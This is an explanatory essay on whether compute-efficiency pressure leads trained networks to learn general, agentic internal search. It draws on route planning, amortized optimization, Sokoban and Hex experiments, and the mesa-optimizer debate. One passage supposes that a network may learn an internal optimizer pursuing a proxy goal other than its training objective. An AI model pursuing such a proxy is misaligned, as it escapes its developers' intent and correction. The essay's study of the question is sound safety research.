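# Does pressure for compute efficiency push AI systems toward general, agentic internal search?

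## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A navigation system can find the fastest route between two towns by looking it up in a table that covers every pair of places, or by storing only the map and working the route out when a driver asks. The standard method for working it out, Dijkstra's algorithm, spreads outward from the starting point, always moving to the nearest junction it has not yet processed, until it reaches the destination. Bast, Delling and colleagues (2015), in *Route Planning in Transportation Networks*, compared the two approaches on a road map of Western Europe with 18 million junctions. Dijkstra's algorithm took about 2.2 seconds and examined 9.3 million junctions per query, using data that fit in 0.4 gibibytes. They estimated that the table would answer in 0.06 microseconds but would take about 145 hours to fill and more than a petabyte of memory to store.

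Practical systems do some of the work in advance and the rest at query time. One method, contraction hierarchies, takes five minutes to add shortcuts to the map, after which a search covers only about 280 junctions and takes 110 microseconds. Both times have since fallen. For a North American map of 87 million junctions, *Parallel Contraction Hierarchies Can Be Efficient and Scalable* (2024) gives 23 seconds of preparation and 93 microseconds per query, compared with 7.2 seconds per query for Dijkstra's algorithm.

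The same trade-off arises inside a trained neural network, but there training, rather than an engineer, determines the method. If problems get harder while the computing allowed for each answer stays fixed, does training favour a network that answers from stored rules or one that searches by generating options and comparing them? If a network does learn to search, does the search work on tasks other than the one it was trained on?

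### The machinery

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the outputs score better on some measure. The network computes in layers, each of which transforms the numbers from the layer before. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and one run of an input through all the layers is called a forward pass. For example, the language model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has 40 layers and 552 billion weights in its main network, and it uses 16 billion of those weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes.

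Layers must run in order because each takes the previous layer's output as its input. Serial depth is the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. Making a layer wider adds computation without adding serial depth, which matters for any procedure in which each step depends on the one before it.

A network can get more depth from the same weights through recurrence, which means running the same layers repeatedly and feeding the results back in. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studies a small example with 1.29 million weights. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. The network runs its three recurrent layers three times per move, for nine layers of sequential computation, and carries some of its activations over to the next move. It learned by reinforcement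 learning, without being shown correct plans. It tried actions and received a numerical reward, and training made the better-rewarded actions more likely. The reward was 10 points for finishing a level and a point for each box on a target, with a small deduction for every step.

Most language models have no recurrence within a forward pass. But each token a model writes becomes input to the next pass, so the model can use its own text as a scratchpad. The text before the final answer is the chain of thought, and a longer chain allows more serial steps of computation. Test-time compute is the compute used to answer a query, as opposed to training the model. The inference budget is the most compute a system may use on one decision or answer.

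### How an answer comes about, and where

Amortized computation means answering through a learned mapping from problem to answer. The term is borrowed from accounting because most of the computation happens in training and is spread across later answers. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes the usual setting, in which similar problems recur and a network learns to predict their solutions from their shared structure. This can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem afresh. Unlike the route table, the network has no separate entry for each case. It generalises, so it can answer a problem that was not in its training data, though its answer may be wrong.

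Explicit search means generating several candidate plans or answers at decision time, evaluating them and choosing among them. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a post from the AI company Conjecture, makes nearly the same distinction, contrasting explicit search, which it calls "direct" optimization, with "amortized" optimization. According to the post, people in AI safety care about the distinction because a search with enough computing can arrive at behaviour quite unlike anything the system did before, whereas amortized answers tend to stay close to the training data.

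Many strong systems combine search with heuristics, which are rules that take little compute and give a good answer, or narrow the options, in a certain kind of case. In the Go program AlphaGo, a network suggests promising moves, which serve as heuristics. The network also estimates how good positions are, and a search uses both the suggestions and the estimates.

Searches also differ in where they take place. A search program is hand-written code that runs the search and calls the network to guide or score the options. The best-known kind is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many lines of play and puts more effort into those that look good so far. Written-out search takes place in the text a language model produces before answering. Internal search would run entirely in a network's activations, with no outside program or written steps, which makes it by far the hardest to detect.

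In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built both visible kinds of search on a language model for board games. With Monte Carlo tree search calling the model, they reached grandmaster level at chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision. They also trained the model to write out a small tree of moves, replies and scores, and its play got stronger as they allowed it a larger search. In one example position, the model's immediate answer was a move to d6, while the written tree found the only winning move, a capture on g6. Schultz and colleagues call this second version "internal search" because no outside controller runs it, but the term can mislead anyone comparing papers, since the tree is visible in the text.

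The two distinctions are separate, so a network that plays without a search program may be answering by amortized computation or searching in its activations. Its skill alone doesn't show which. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no procedure for finding ways to do so, because its designer did the searching. They therefore define an optimizer by its internal structure, as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A trained model that does this is a mesa-optimizer.

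### A plan is not yet a search

Researchers can sometimes decode a network's upcoming moves from its activations, but by Taufeeque and colleagues' definitions, this does not prove that the network is searching.

They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan when two conditions hold. First, a simple model m, such as logistic regression, can read the plan from the network's present state z. That is, for a later state s of the game, m(z, s) matches, with sufficient accuracy, the action that the network will take in s. Second, when researchers edit z so that m reads out a different plan, the network must act on that plan. Search, which requires more than either condition, is a process that generates several plans, complete or partial, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value.

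The tampering condition is needed because a probe, a model trained to read activations, shows only that some information is present. *Searching for Search*, another Conjecture post, discusses probes that recovered "king safety" from the activations of the chess network AlphaZero. The probes may have detected something correlated with king safety, such as the number of pieces left on the board. A more powerful probe might also do the planning itself. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses this problem by using a decoder that outputs every step of the plan at once. A decoder that produced one step at a time could guess each step from the previous one, and would then output coherent plans even if the activations barely contained them.

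A plan that passes both tests can still come from amortized computation. A commuter who has driven the same way for years can recite every turn in advance, and would drive differently if someone changed the list in her head, but she can do this without comparing routes. To show search, researchers would have to find rival plans in the activations, a score for each, and a choice that follows the scores and ideally flips when they edit one. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causal plan in the Sokoban network but no such comparison, and marked that negative result as low confidence. In 2025, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found competing path segments in the same network and a winner-takes-all choice between them, which they describe in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Negative results like the first are generally fragile, because a probe looks for candidates in one format and a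 network may hold them in another.

Look-ahead is any use of information about future states or moves to choose the current move. It is a looser term than "plan" or "search" because it requires neither a full plan nor a comparison of alternatives.

### Three things called efficiency

Whether efficiency favours search depends on which resource is scarce. Scarce storage creates pressure toward short programs or few parameters. If compute is scarce, the answer also depends on whether each decision has a fixed compute limit or the system is penalised for each unit of compute it uses.

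In the road map example, scarce memory rules out the full table. If the system must answer within a millisecond, Dijkstra's algorithm is too slow, contraction hierarchies easily meet the limit, and any further speed has no value. If every microsecond costs money and memory is cheap, hub labelling looks better than either Dijkstra's algorithm or contraction hierarchies. It stores a list of distances for each junction, so it never searches the map, and it answers in 0.56 microseconds from 18.8 gibibytes of data.

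In learned systems, the sharpest conflict is between making a program short and making it fast. *Searching for Search* gives an example from chess. A program much shorter than a book of openings could in principle find the same moves by searching ahead, but it would need far more computation to run. Hubinger and colleagues accordingly expect a penalty on program length to favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time to disfavour them.

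A single measure can combine program length and running time, but the result then depends on the exchange rate between them. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) uses Levin complexity, which scores an output x by the smallest value of |p| + log time(p) over all programs p that produce x, where |p| is the program's length in bits. Suppose two programs give the same output. One holds a million bits of stored answers and runs for a thousand steps. The other is a thousand bits long and searches for a trillion steps. With logarithms to base 2, the first scores about 1,000,010 and the second about 1,040. Search scores much lower, and so better, because doubling the running time adds only as much to the score as one extra bit of program. An electricity bill grows in proportion to running time, so by that measure the stored answers would soon be cheaper.

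The difference between a cap and a price shows up when developers train language models to reason. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, had models solve three problems in one response under a fixed budget of 5,120 tokens, and rewarded correct answers in the right format, with nothing for brevity. Within the budget a token was free. When they dropped this scheme and subtracted a penalty for length, training collapsed: responses shrank and accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that hard constraints are fundamentally better than penalties, which seems too strong, because a production model already uses a penalty. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* the reward for a response drops by

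min{C, k(b) × ℓ / L}

where ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, L is a reference length and C limits the total deduction. The price k(b) shrinks exponentially as the requested effort level b rises from 1 to 100. So a price can work, at least if someone bounds it and tunes it. *LACONIC* (2026) shows that the two can also blend: the developer sets a token budget, and the training procedure adjusts the price until the average response sits near it.

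A network that is penalized for using compute can still use a lot of it on a hard problem if the better answer outweighs the penalty, but a network with a compute cap can't exceed the cap, however valuable the answer is. Giving a network harder problems on a fixed compute budget is an example of a cap. Every network without recurrence has a built-in cap, because a single forward pass has a limited number of layers.

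### Does search appear, is it general, is it agentic?

The phrase "general, agentic internal search" combines three properties. A system can have some of them without the others, so it helps to consider each separately.

Whether search appears in a system is a question about the system's internal mechanism. The evidence for search, as described above, is the presence of candidates, evaluations of them and a choice between them.

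General-purpose search is a planning process that accepts many different goals and returns a plan for each. *Searching for Search* describes this requirement as retargeting, meaning that the goal must be an input to the search rather than built into it. Dijkstra's algorithm meets this requirement for any destination on any road map. A network that could search only for ways to get boxes onto targets would not meet it, even if it did that task very well.

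A system is agentic if it chooses actions over time in pursuit of a goal, based on their expected consequences. A navigation system can search for a route to any destination, but it is not agentic, because it stops once it has produced the route. A neural network can also optimize internally without being agentic. Some researchers have argued that language-model architectures carry out a small internal optimization when they fit a line to examples in their input, and Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) reply that this does not amount to agentic behaviour. Their own Sokoban player is closer to being agentic but not general, since it acts toward a goal over dozens of moves but always has the same goal.

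## When stored answers are cheaper than search

Explicit search and amortized computation can solve the same problem at very different prices. Let x describe a problem, y a possible answer and f(y; x) the cost of that answer. For a driver, x is a start and a destination, y is a route and f is the travel time. Explicit search finds the answer with the lowest cost,

y*(x) = argmin over y of f(y; x)

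and does so afresh for every x. Amortized computation instead trains one function ŷ so that ŷ(x) comes close to y*(x) across a whole distribution of problems, p(x).

Amos describes two ways to train such a function. In regression, a solver first works out y*(x) for many examples, and training then minimises the average squared distance between the function's answers and the solver's:

E‖ŷ(x) − y*(x)‖², with x drawn from p(x)

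This is a form of distillation, which means training a network to reproduce the outputs of a slower system. It can fail when several answers are equally good, because the network may average them. For example, the average of a route north of a lake and a route south of it runs through the water. Objective-based training needs no solved examples. It minimises the average of f(ŷ(x); x), the objective value of the network's own answers, but it can get stuck on answers that no small change would improve.

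After training, the network is fast because it doesn't need to evaluate f. Amos timed a network that summarises images of handwritten digits as a few hidden variables. It processed a batch of 1,024 images in 0.4 milliseconds, while an optimizer starting from scratch took about 8 seconds. For a simulated humanoid body, a trained network computed the joint forces about 1,000 times faster than an optimizer did.

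These speeds hold only for problems like those in p(x). Amos adds that amortization rarely makes an intractable problem tractable. In most of the successful cases, a standard method could already solve each problem, and the difficulty was solving so many.

### The amortization gap

The price of the shortcut is the amortization gap, the extra cost of the network's answer compared with the best one:

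gap(x) = f(ŷ(x); x) − f(y*(x); x)

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured it for image models. In these models an encoder network looks at an image and predicts a probability distribution over the hidden variables behind it. Cremer and colleagues compared each prediction with the best distribution of the same simple shape, which they found by optimizing separately for each image. The average gap was 1.3 nats for handwritten digits, 4.2 for pictures of clothing and 37.5 for simplified colour photographs. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7.)

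The trend looks stronger in the raw numbers than it is, because photographs contain more data and every kind of error is larger on them. But the gap also grew as a share of the total error, from 48% to 58% to 72%. The rest of the error came from the simple shape of the distributions. All these images came from the training set, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the gap. A larger encoder narrowed it to 1.1 nats for digits and 3.1 for clothing.

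### A learned guess and K steps of refinement

A system can also use a learned first guess and then improve it. Amos calls this semi-amortized optimization. In a common version, the function supplies y₀ and the system then takes K steps of gradient descent:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − α∇f(yₜ₋₁; x), for t = 1, …, K

The gradient ∇f points in the direction in which f increases fastest, so each step moves the answer a short way in the opposite direction to lower f, and α sets the step length. With K = 0, the system is fully amortized. Gradient descent is a narrow sort of search because each step yields only one new candidate.

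*Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization* (Pan, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) shows how much stored knowledge a simple system needs if it can run only K steps on each new problem. The system stores M solved problems. Given a new problem, it retrieves the solution to the most similar stored one and refines it for K steps.

Their clearest result covers problems whose cost surface is a well-rounded bowl, where each step multiplies the remaining error by some factor ρ below 1. If d numbers describe a problem and the system may be wrong by at most ε, then the memory it needs lies, up to constants, between

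(ρᴷ/√ε)ᵈ and (ρᴷ/ε)ᵈ

The exponent d appears because the stored problems have to cover the d-dimensional space of possible problems, which takes about (1/r)ᵈ points at spacing r. Refinement allows wider spacing, since a worse first guess can still reach the target in K steps.

In one of the paper's test problems, d was 6 and ρ was about 0.77. By the formula, one more refinement step reduces the error there as much as a nearly fivefold increase in memory. If the target is an error of one in a thousand, memory stops helping after about 26 steps, because that many steps reach the target from any starting point.

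Memory helps much more when the function being minimized is flat near its minimum and gradient descent converges slowly. Speeding up a fast method by a given factor requires memory that grows exponentially with K, whereas polynomial growth is enough for a slow method. Experiments by Pan and colleagues fit this. Extra memory barely reduced the number of steps on the problem with a rounded minimum but reduced it substantially on those with flatter minima. They conclude that amortization helps most where making a decision takes a lot of computation.

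That conclusion probably carries over to neural networks better than the formulas do. The theory assumes that problems are convex, meaning any local minimum is also a global one, and that the system looks up the nearest stored case. Puzzles and board games aren't convex, and a trained network can interpolate between cases and may need far less memory.

### How many queries repay the training

Suppose that training costs C, a search costs s per query and a lookup costs l. Answering N queries costs Ns by search and C + Nl by lookup. The two are equal at

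N = C / (s − l)

Beyond that number of queries, the stored answers are cheaper. If l is as large as s, they never are.

Bast and colleagues give preparation and query times for the road map of Western Europe. By those figures, the complete table saves enough query time over Dijkstra's algorithm to make up for its preparation after about 239,000 queries, and contraction hierarchies do so after 137. For someone who already has contraction hierarchies, the table would save so little time per query that recovering its extra preparation time would take about 4.8 billion queries, even ignoring the memory it needs.

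Once a lookup takes much less compute than a search, N is close to C/s, and making the lookup faster hardly changes it. Harder problems raise s, which favours stored answers, but they usually raise C too, so difficulty alone doesn't determine which method uses less compute.

The formula leaves out two things. Stored answers go stale, and only the queries that arrive before then count towards N. A table that takes 145 hours to fill is useless if the roads change every hour. The formula also treats the two answers as equally good. If g is the average amortization gap, converted into the same units as computing cost, the break-even point becomes

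N = C / (s − l − g)

and when errors are expensive enough there isn't one. Even without errors, Amos notes, training often costs more than solving the original problems would have.

### A small map with closed roads

Suppose a map has 1,000 junctions and 3,000 two-way roads. A table giving the next junction for every start and goal has 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 entries, which a phone can store easily. If any one road might be closed, a separate table for each closure brings the total to 3,000 × 999,000, or about 3 billion entries. Covering every pair of closed roads takes about 4.5 trillion. A search needs only the map and a list of closed roads to skip.

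The table could be much smaller, because closing a road changes the best route only for trips that used that road. If the average route uses 20 roads, there are at most 20 × 999,000, or about 20 million, exceptions to store. A trained network could exploit this kind of regularity, so 3 billion is not an estimate of how large the network would have to be. But a second closure adds more exceptions, because it matters whenever it falls on the detour around the first. If detours are about as long as the original routes, the number of exceptions rises to around 400 million.

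Search can fail when the system has to answer within a fixed number of steps. Suppose it can process at most 500 junctions per query. For a random destination, Dijkstra's algorithm processes about 500 on average and up to 1,000 at worst, so it would run out of steps on roughly half of all trips.

A method from Goldberg and Harrelson (2003), in *Computing the Shortest Path*, gets around this by storing a small amount of well-chosen information. Before any queries arrive, the system picks a few junctions as landmarks and stores every junction's distance to each of them. With 16 landmarks, that comes to 16,000 numbers for the small map. During a query, these distances give a minimum for how far any junction u is from the goal t. For a landmark L,

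d(u, t) ≥ d(u, L) − d(t, L)

because travelling from u to L by way of t can't be shorter than the best route from u to L. If u is 50 kilometres from the landmark and the goal is 20 kilometres from it, then u is at least 30 kilometres from the goal. The search adds the largest such minimum to the distance already travelled and always processes the junction with the smallest total. It therefore heads towards the goal instead of spreading in all directions, and it still finds the shortest route.

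Goldberg and Harrelson found that on real road maps, the search processed 4 to 30 junctions for each junction on the route, and closer to 4 on most maps. If the same ratios held on the small map, a 20-junction route would take 80 to 600 steps, so only the worst cases would exceed the cap.

| Method | Numbers stored besides the map | The same, if any one road may close | Junctions processed per query |
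|---|---|---|---|
| Full next-step table | 999,000 | About 3 billion | None, only lookups |
| Plain search | None | None | About 500 on average, up to 1,000 |
| 16 landmarks and a search | 16,000 | 16,000 | About 80 to 600 |

The number of stored landmark distances doesn't grow with the number of possible closures. Closing a road can only make trips longer, so a minimum distance computed on the open map is still a valid minimum. Delling and Wagner (2007), in *Landmark-Based Routing in Dynamic Graphs*, used this to handle traffic jams without recomputing the stored distances. The search may take longer when a jam lies on the best route, but its answer stays correct. The answer can be wrong only if a road becomes faster than its stored value.

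Delling and Wagner also measured how much the stored distances reduce search on the European map. A search from both ends at once processed 4.8 million junctions without landmarks and about 75,000 with 16 of them. Going from 8 landmarks to 64 took eight times the memory and made queries 6.5 times faster. At least over that range, query speed rose almost in proportion to memory.

When problems vary in too many ways to store the answers and the budget is too small for a plain search, the best system on this map stores something that narrows the search. A fixed budget therefore doesn't simply favour stored answers or search.

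People also seem to combine stored results with fresh computation. In *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, Samuel Gershman and Noah Goodman (2014) argued that a brain facing many related questions would waste effort by working out each one from scratch. They proposed that people store the results of smaller inferences and use them to build later answers. In their experiments, some participants answered a simple probability question before a complex one that contained it. Their answers to the simple question predicted their answers to the complex one, which they also answered faster. The results suggest that people reuse parts of earlier computations, which is closer to storing the landmarks than to storing the full table.

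### When one more step is worth taking

A system with both stored answers and a search has to decide when to stop searching. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald (1991), in *Principles of Metareasoning*, treated each computation as an action with a value of its own. Let a₀ be the action that looks best now and a₁ the action that will look best after computation c. The value of the computation is

V(c) = E[U(a₁)] − E[U(a₀)] − cost(c)

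where U is how well an action turns out, and the expectation covers everything the computation might reveal. The system should go on thinking only while some available computation has a positive value.

Suppose a driver knows that the main road takes 30 minutes and that a side road is equally likely to take 26 or 40. Without checking, the main road is the better choice. Checking has a one-in-two chance of saving 4 minutes, an average of 2, so the driver should check if it takes less than 2 minutes. If the side road took either 31 or 90 minutes, the driver would be much more uncertain about it, but checking would save no time because the main road would be faster either way.

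A full search improves on the stored answer by exactly the amortization gap, gap(x). By the same rule, searching on a given problem is worthwhile only if the expected gap there outweighs the compute the search would use. A good system would answer most queries from memory and search on the few where its memory is unreliable. Where answers are easy to check, Amos suggests doing this by testing the network's answer and passing failures to a slower solver.

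In general the gap is unknown, and estimating the value of a computation also takes compute. Russell and Wefald approximated this value by treating each step as if the system would act immediately after it. This approximation takes little compute, but it can stop a search too early when two steps together would change the decision but neither would alone.

Under a hard cap on steps, a step used in one place is unavailable elsewhere, so the system should use its steps where the expected gain is largest.

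### Trading training for search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measures how much search extra training replaces in learned systems that play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Hex suits the purpose because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules.

Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with the AlphaZero method, in which a network suggests moves, a search program improves them, and the network learns from games played with the improved moves. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, had them play each other and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. A separate program that plays perfectly on these boards set the top of the scale.

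With the search held at 64 positions per move, the training compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and column, or more than 100,000-fold from 3×3 to 9×9. Extra training could therefore make up for harder problems without a larger search. The compute per move was not quite fixed, though, because Jones allowed larger networks on the larger boards.

Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 position to 512. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about 15 times less test-time compute to remain equally strong. At constant strength, test-time compute therefore falls roughly as training compute to the power −1.2. This substitution stops when the search is down to a single position.

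A tenfold increase in training adds far more computing than a fifteenfold cut in search saves on one move. Suppose that training rises from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations and that a network using 500,000 operations per forward pass can then choose a move with 1 pass instead of 15. The extra training takes 9 × 10¹⁶ operations and saves 7 million per move, so it reduces total computing only after about 13 billion moves. That is a large number of moves, but Jones played about 700 million games of Hex just to rate the players.

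Jones had expected an improvement in play to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's moves over the entire distribution of positions. This is the contrast between y*(x) and ŷ. It accounts for the difference in the absolute amounts of compute, but Jones didn't test it, which could be done by training on a narrower range of positions. Jones also measured the exchange rate on only one board size, so we don't know whether it changes as the game gets harder.

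We also can't tell from the exchange rate between training and search whether a better-trained network replaces the search program with heuristics or with internal search. The same uncertainty applies to chess networks trained on a search program's results. Language models allow a similar tradeoff between training and longer chains of thought.

Later work shows that extra training doesn't always make a player stronger. Neumann and Gros (2024) studied AlphaZero players in four other games in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. In Connect Four and Pentago, strength rose smoothly with network size. In Checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds, it rose and then fell. Neumann and Gros kept the search at 300 steps per move, so they didn't test Jones's exchange rate.

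Their results suggest that stored knowledge goes mostly to the positions the networks met most often, since the networks were most accurate there. In Connect Four these are the openings, which also take a conventional solver longest to work out, so the network was most accurate where search needed the most computation. Oware and Checkers games end with few pieces on the board, and the same endings recur often. In Oware, where the effect was clearest, larger networks became better at these endings and worse at the openings. The extra capacity therefore went where it was needed least, because an unguided search can solve such endings by brute force. Neumann and Gros think the large networks probably forgot what they had learned about openings, but they haven't established this as the cause.

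## Do training pressures favour general search or specialised rules?

Whether training favours storage or search depends on which networks its small changes to the weights tend to reach. Training doesn't compare the resources each method needs and pick the more efficient one, as an engineer could. Hubinger and colleagues argued that on complex, varied tasks, training would tend to reach mesa-optimizers, which search internally. Much of the later debate concerns one part of their case, the compression argument.

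### The compression argument

According to the compression argument, training on complex tasks should tend to produce search, because a search procedure is a short description of a complex policy. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. Playing chess well takes a very complex policy, since a player needs a good reply to an enormous number of positions. A network that searches doesn't have to store all these replies. It needs only the rules, a way to score positions and a method for looking ahead. The argument also depends on the assumption that training favours simple networks over complex ones.

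Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a single long maze. As an invented example, suppose that storing a route takes 2 bits per step, enough to pick one of four directions, and that a general maze solver takes 2,000 bits. For one maze, the solver takes fewer bits once the route has more than 1,000 steps. If each route has only 50 steps, the solver takes fewer bits once there are more than 20 mazes. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, with enough pressure towards short descriptions, training on just one maze could produce a network that solves all mazes.

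The argument doesn't apply to every task. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so there is no complex policy to compress. Classifying random noise requires a complex policy, but the noise has no structure that a shorter program could exploit.

Whether training favours simple networks is harder to settle. Hubinger and colleagues think almost every training method does, for several reasons. Developers may penalise large weights or make parts of a network share weights. Even without such measures, networks seem to fit simple functions more readily. And a small network has to get as much performance as it can from few parameters.

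### How variety favours search

Another argument from Hubinger and colleagues doesn't depend on simplicity. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search in each situation costs f(x) of those bits. Training divides the rest among the N situations, so each situation receives

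(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total. The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

If f rises ever more steeply, the best x is the point where f′(x) = N, or the largest x that training can reach if that is smaller. Search therefore tends to increase with N, the number of kinds of situation. For example, let f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. With 10 kinds of situation, the best x is 5, so search supplies only 5 of about 1,000 bits and stored rules supply the rest. With 100 kinds, search supplies 50 of 125 bits. With 200 or more, training puts everything into search.

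Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its strongest assumption is that every situation needs a completely different policy. If rules learned in one situation help in others, the effective N is much smaller than the number of situations.

They also list other conditions that should make learned search more or less likely:

| Condition | Effect on search | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The task involves predicting people | More likely | People plan, so a network that models them may reuse the same machinery |
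| The network has memory, as in recurrence | More likely | It can save intermediate results and compute for longer |
| Selection acts on a compact code, as evolution acts on DNA | More likely | The code has to describe the brain briefly |
| The task is narrow | Less likely | Fixed rules are enough |
| Training penalises running time | Less likely | It pays to work out heuristics in advance |
| Training proceeds by small improvements | Less likely | A half-built search may not help at all |
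| A search program is already attached | Less likely | The network gains less from searching itself |

Increasing a network's size has opposing effects on how likely it is to learn search. A larger network can represent more algorithms, including search, but it is under less pressure to compress.

A penalty on running time also has a drawback, according to Hubinger and colleagues. It makes mesa-optimizers less likely, but may give any that still arise the wrong goal. Suppose evolution had made people care only about spreading their genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, a child would have to work out that the injury slightly lowers its chance of having children twenty years later. Because a stubbed toe hurts, the child has a reason to avoid it without doing that calculation. Similarly, a network with limited running time may do better by pursuing a proxy that is easier to compute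 than by working out how each action serves the objective it was trained on.

### The objection from fixed compute

In August 2022 Ivan Vendrov objected that the compression argument relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the job, which ignores running time. A very short program can sort a list by shuffling it at random until it happens to be in order, but for 20 items that takes about 2.4 billion billion shuffles on average. People like short programs partly because programmers' time usually costs more than computer time. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, instead starts with a fixed number of layers and operations and adjusts the weights to get the best score out of them.

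In that setting, search takes operations away from other uses. Suppose a network can perform 1,000 operations per answer and a careful evaluation of a move takes 100. It could evaluate ten moves carefully or a hundred crudely. It could also use all 1,000 operations to recognise the type of position and apply a good rule for it. Which option works best does not depend on description length. The formula from Hubinger and colleagues omits this tradeoff. They note that limited computing power puts some upper bound on x, but below that bound, search in their model takes nothing away from the stored rules.

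Vendrov allowed for exceptions in which training could favour search. Randomised mazes and similar tasks have few regularities to exploit, so a network loses little by searching, and even a weak bias towards simplicity could be enough to produce search. An information bottleneck could also favour it. The genome is such a bottleneck in evolution, and future training methods might have one too, for instance if many computers had to train a network together over slow connections.

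*Searching for Search* adds that search may not have a short description in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A program can call the same subroutine many times, but a transformer's layers have separate weights, so training has to build the subroutine again wherever the network uses it. Suppose 1,500 of the maze solver's 2,000 bits describe a subroutine that it uses ten times. Without reuse, the solver grows to 15,500 bits, and the number of 50-step mazes needed to justify it rises from 20 to 155.

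### Selection and control

Vendrov's objection applies only to processes that compare candidates, which Abram Demski calls selection processes in *Selection vs Control* (2019). They can try any option, get feedback on how good it is and try again, and only the final choice matters. A control process gets one path through the world, and every step matters. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which corrects its course as it flies.

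A controller can be quite capable without selection, that is, without comparing alternatives. A thermostat pushes a room towards a target temperature, and a plant achieves complicated things in a complicated environment although it seems to contain no explicit target. A guided missile may even use a simple model of where its target is moving and still steer by formula. Chess programs are controllers that use selection, since they have to play each game well move by move and do so by searching. According to Demski, putting selection inside a controller is the best way we know to build a powerful one.

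Hubinger and colleagues restricted their definition of an optimizer to selection. Demski thinks systems start to look like agents somewhat before they contain a search. If so, a network could steer towards a goal by control alone, even if Vendrov is right about search. We could then infer little about whether a network is agentic from evidence that it compares no plans.

### The reply: efficient search looks different

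Two days after Vendrov's post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth replied in *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) that the critics had the wrong picture of search. They imagined a process that generates whole plans and discards the bad ones, which is indeed wasteful.

People usually plan in steps, each of which rules out a large set of plans without examining any of them in detail. Someone who wants to buy groceries on a busy day first looks for a free slot in the calendar, because time is the tightest constraint. They can choose the shop later, since there is probably one near wherever they will be. Frozen food has to go home quickly, so a slot at the end of the day is best.

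Breaking a problem into parts can greatly reduce the search. Suppose a plan consists of ten choices with ten options each, and only one option works for each choice. There are 10 billion possible plans, but someone who can settle the choices one at a time has to check at most 100 options. Leon Lang, commenting on the post, objected that settling each choice still seems to involve going through options. johnswentworth answered that trial and error is fine within a small subproblem, and that most of the work lies in breaking the large problem down. The reduction depends on the task, however, because choices that all affect one another can't be settled separately.

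#### Problem relaxation

An efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics tend to be specialised. If a network needed new ones for every goal, there would be little advantage in a general search. The reply to this is that a general method can produce heuristics for many goals. The best-understood one is problem relaxation:

1. Start with a problem that has many constraints, and ignore most of them.
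2. Solve the easier problem that remains.
3. Use its solution to guide the search on the full problem.

In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a problem with an obvious solution, a straight line to the exit. Its length tells the search which directions to try first. If h(u) is this straight-line distance from a point u to the exit and d(u) is the true walking distance, then

h(u) ≤ d(u)

because adding walls can't make the best route shorter. The search algorithm A* uses this lower bound in the same way as the landmark method for road maps uses its own, so it still finds the shortest route.

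The straight-line heuristic depends on the environment but hardly on the goal, because it works for any exit. johnswentworth expects this to be typical. Problems in one environment share many constraints, such as a person's limited time and money, so a heuristic based on those constraints helps with many goals. In a spiral maze, however, the straight-line heuristic leads the search towards walls, and A* may examine nearly as many points as a search without the heuristic.

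#### Retargetability

A retargetable search, which takes its goal as an input, can be useful even to a network whose final goal never changes, because its subproblems can have different goals. For example, a search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle can involve searches for routes to San Francisco or Sacramento, and one procedure can handle them all if it accepts different endpoints. A retargetable search is also more compact than a separate solver for each subproblem, provided that the network can reuse it.

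The two sides partly disagree about what "search" means. Vendrov means explicit search, which compares candidates. For johnswentworth, general-purpose search is anything that takes a problem from a wide range and returns a plan that solves it. Oliver Sourbut pointed out in the comments that this seems to include fitting a line to data by matrix inversion, which doesn't compare candidates. A network could therefore fit johnswentworth's definition without doing explicit search. Another commenter, TurnTrout, suggested calling what johnswentworth describes general-purpose planning.

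### What Vendrov conceded

In a comment on the reply, Vendrov agreed that problem relaxation is a strong argument for expecting training to produce something like A* inside a network, despite the extra computation. He also agreed that subproblems strengthen the case, but only in recurrent networks, which can reuse the same weights on each subproblem. Overall, the post had moved him substantially towards expecting internal search.

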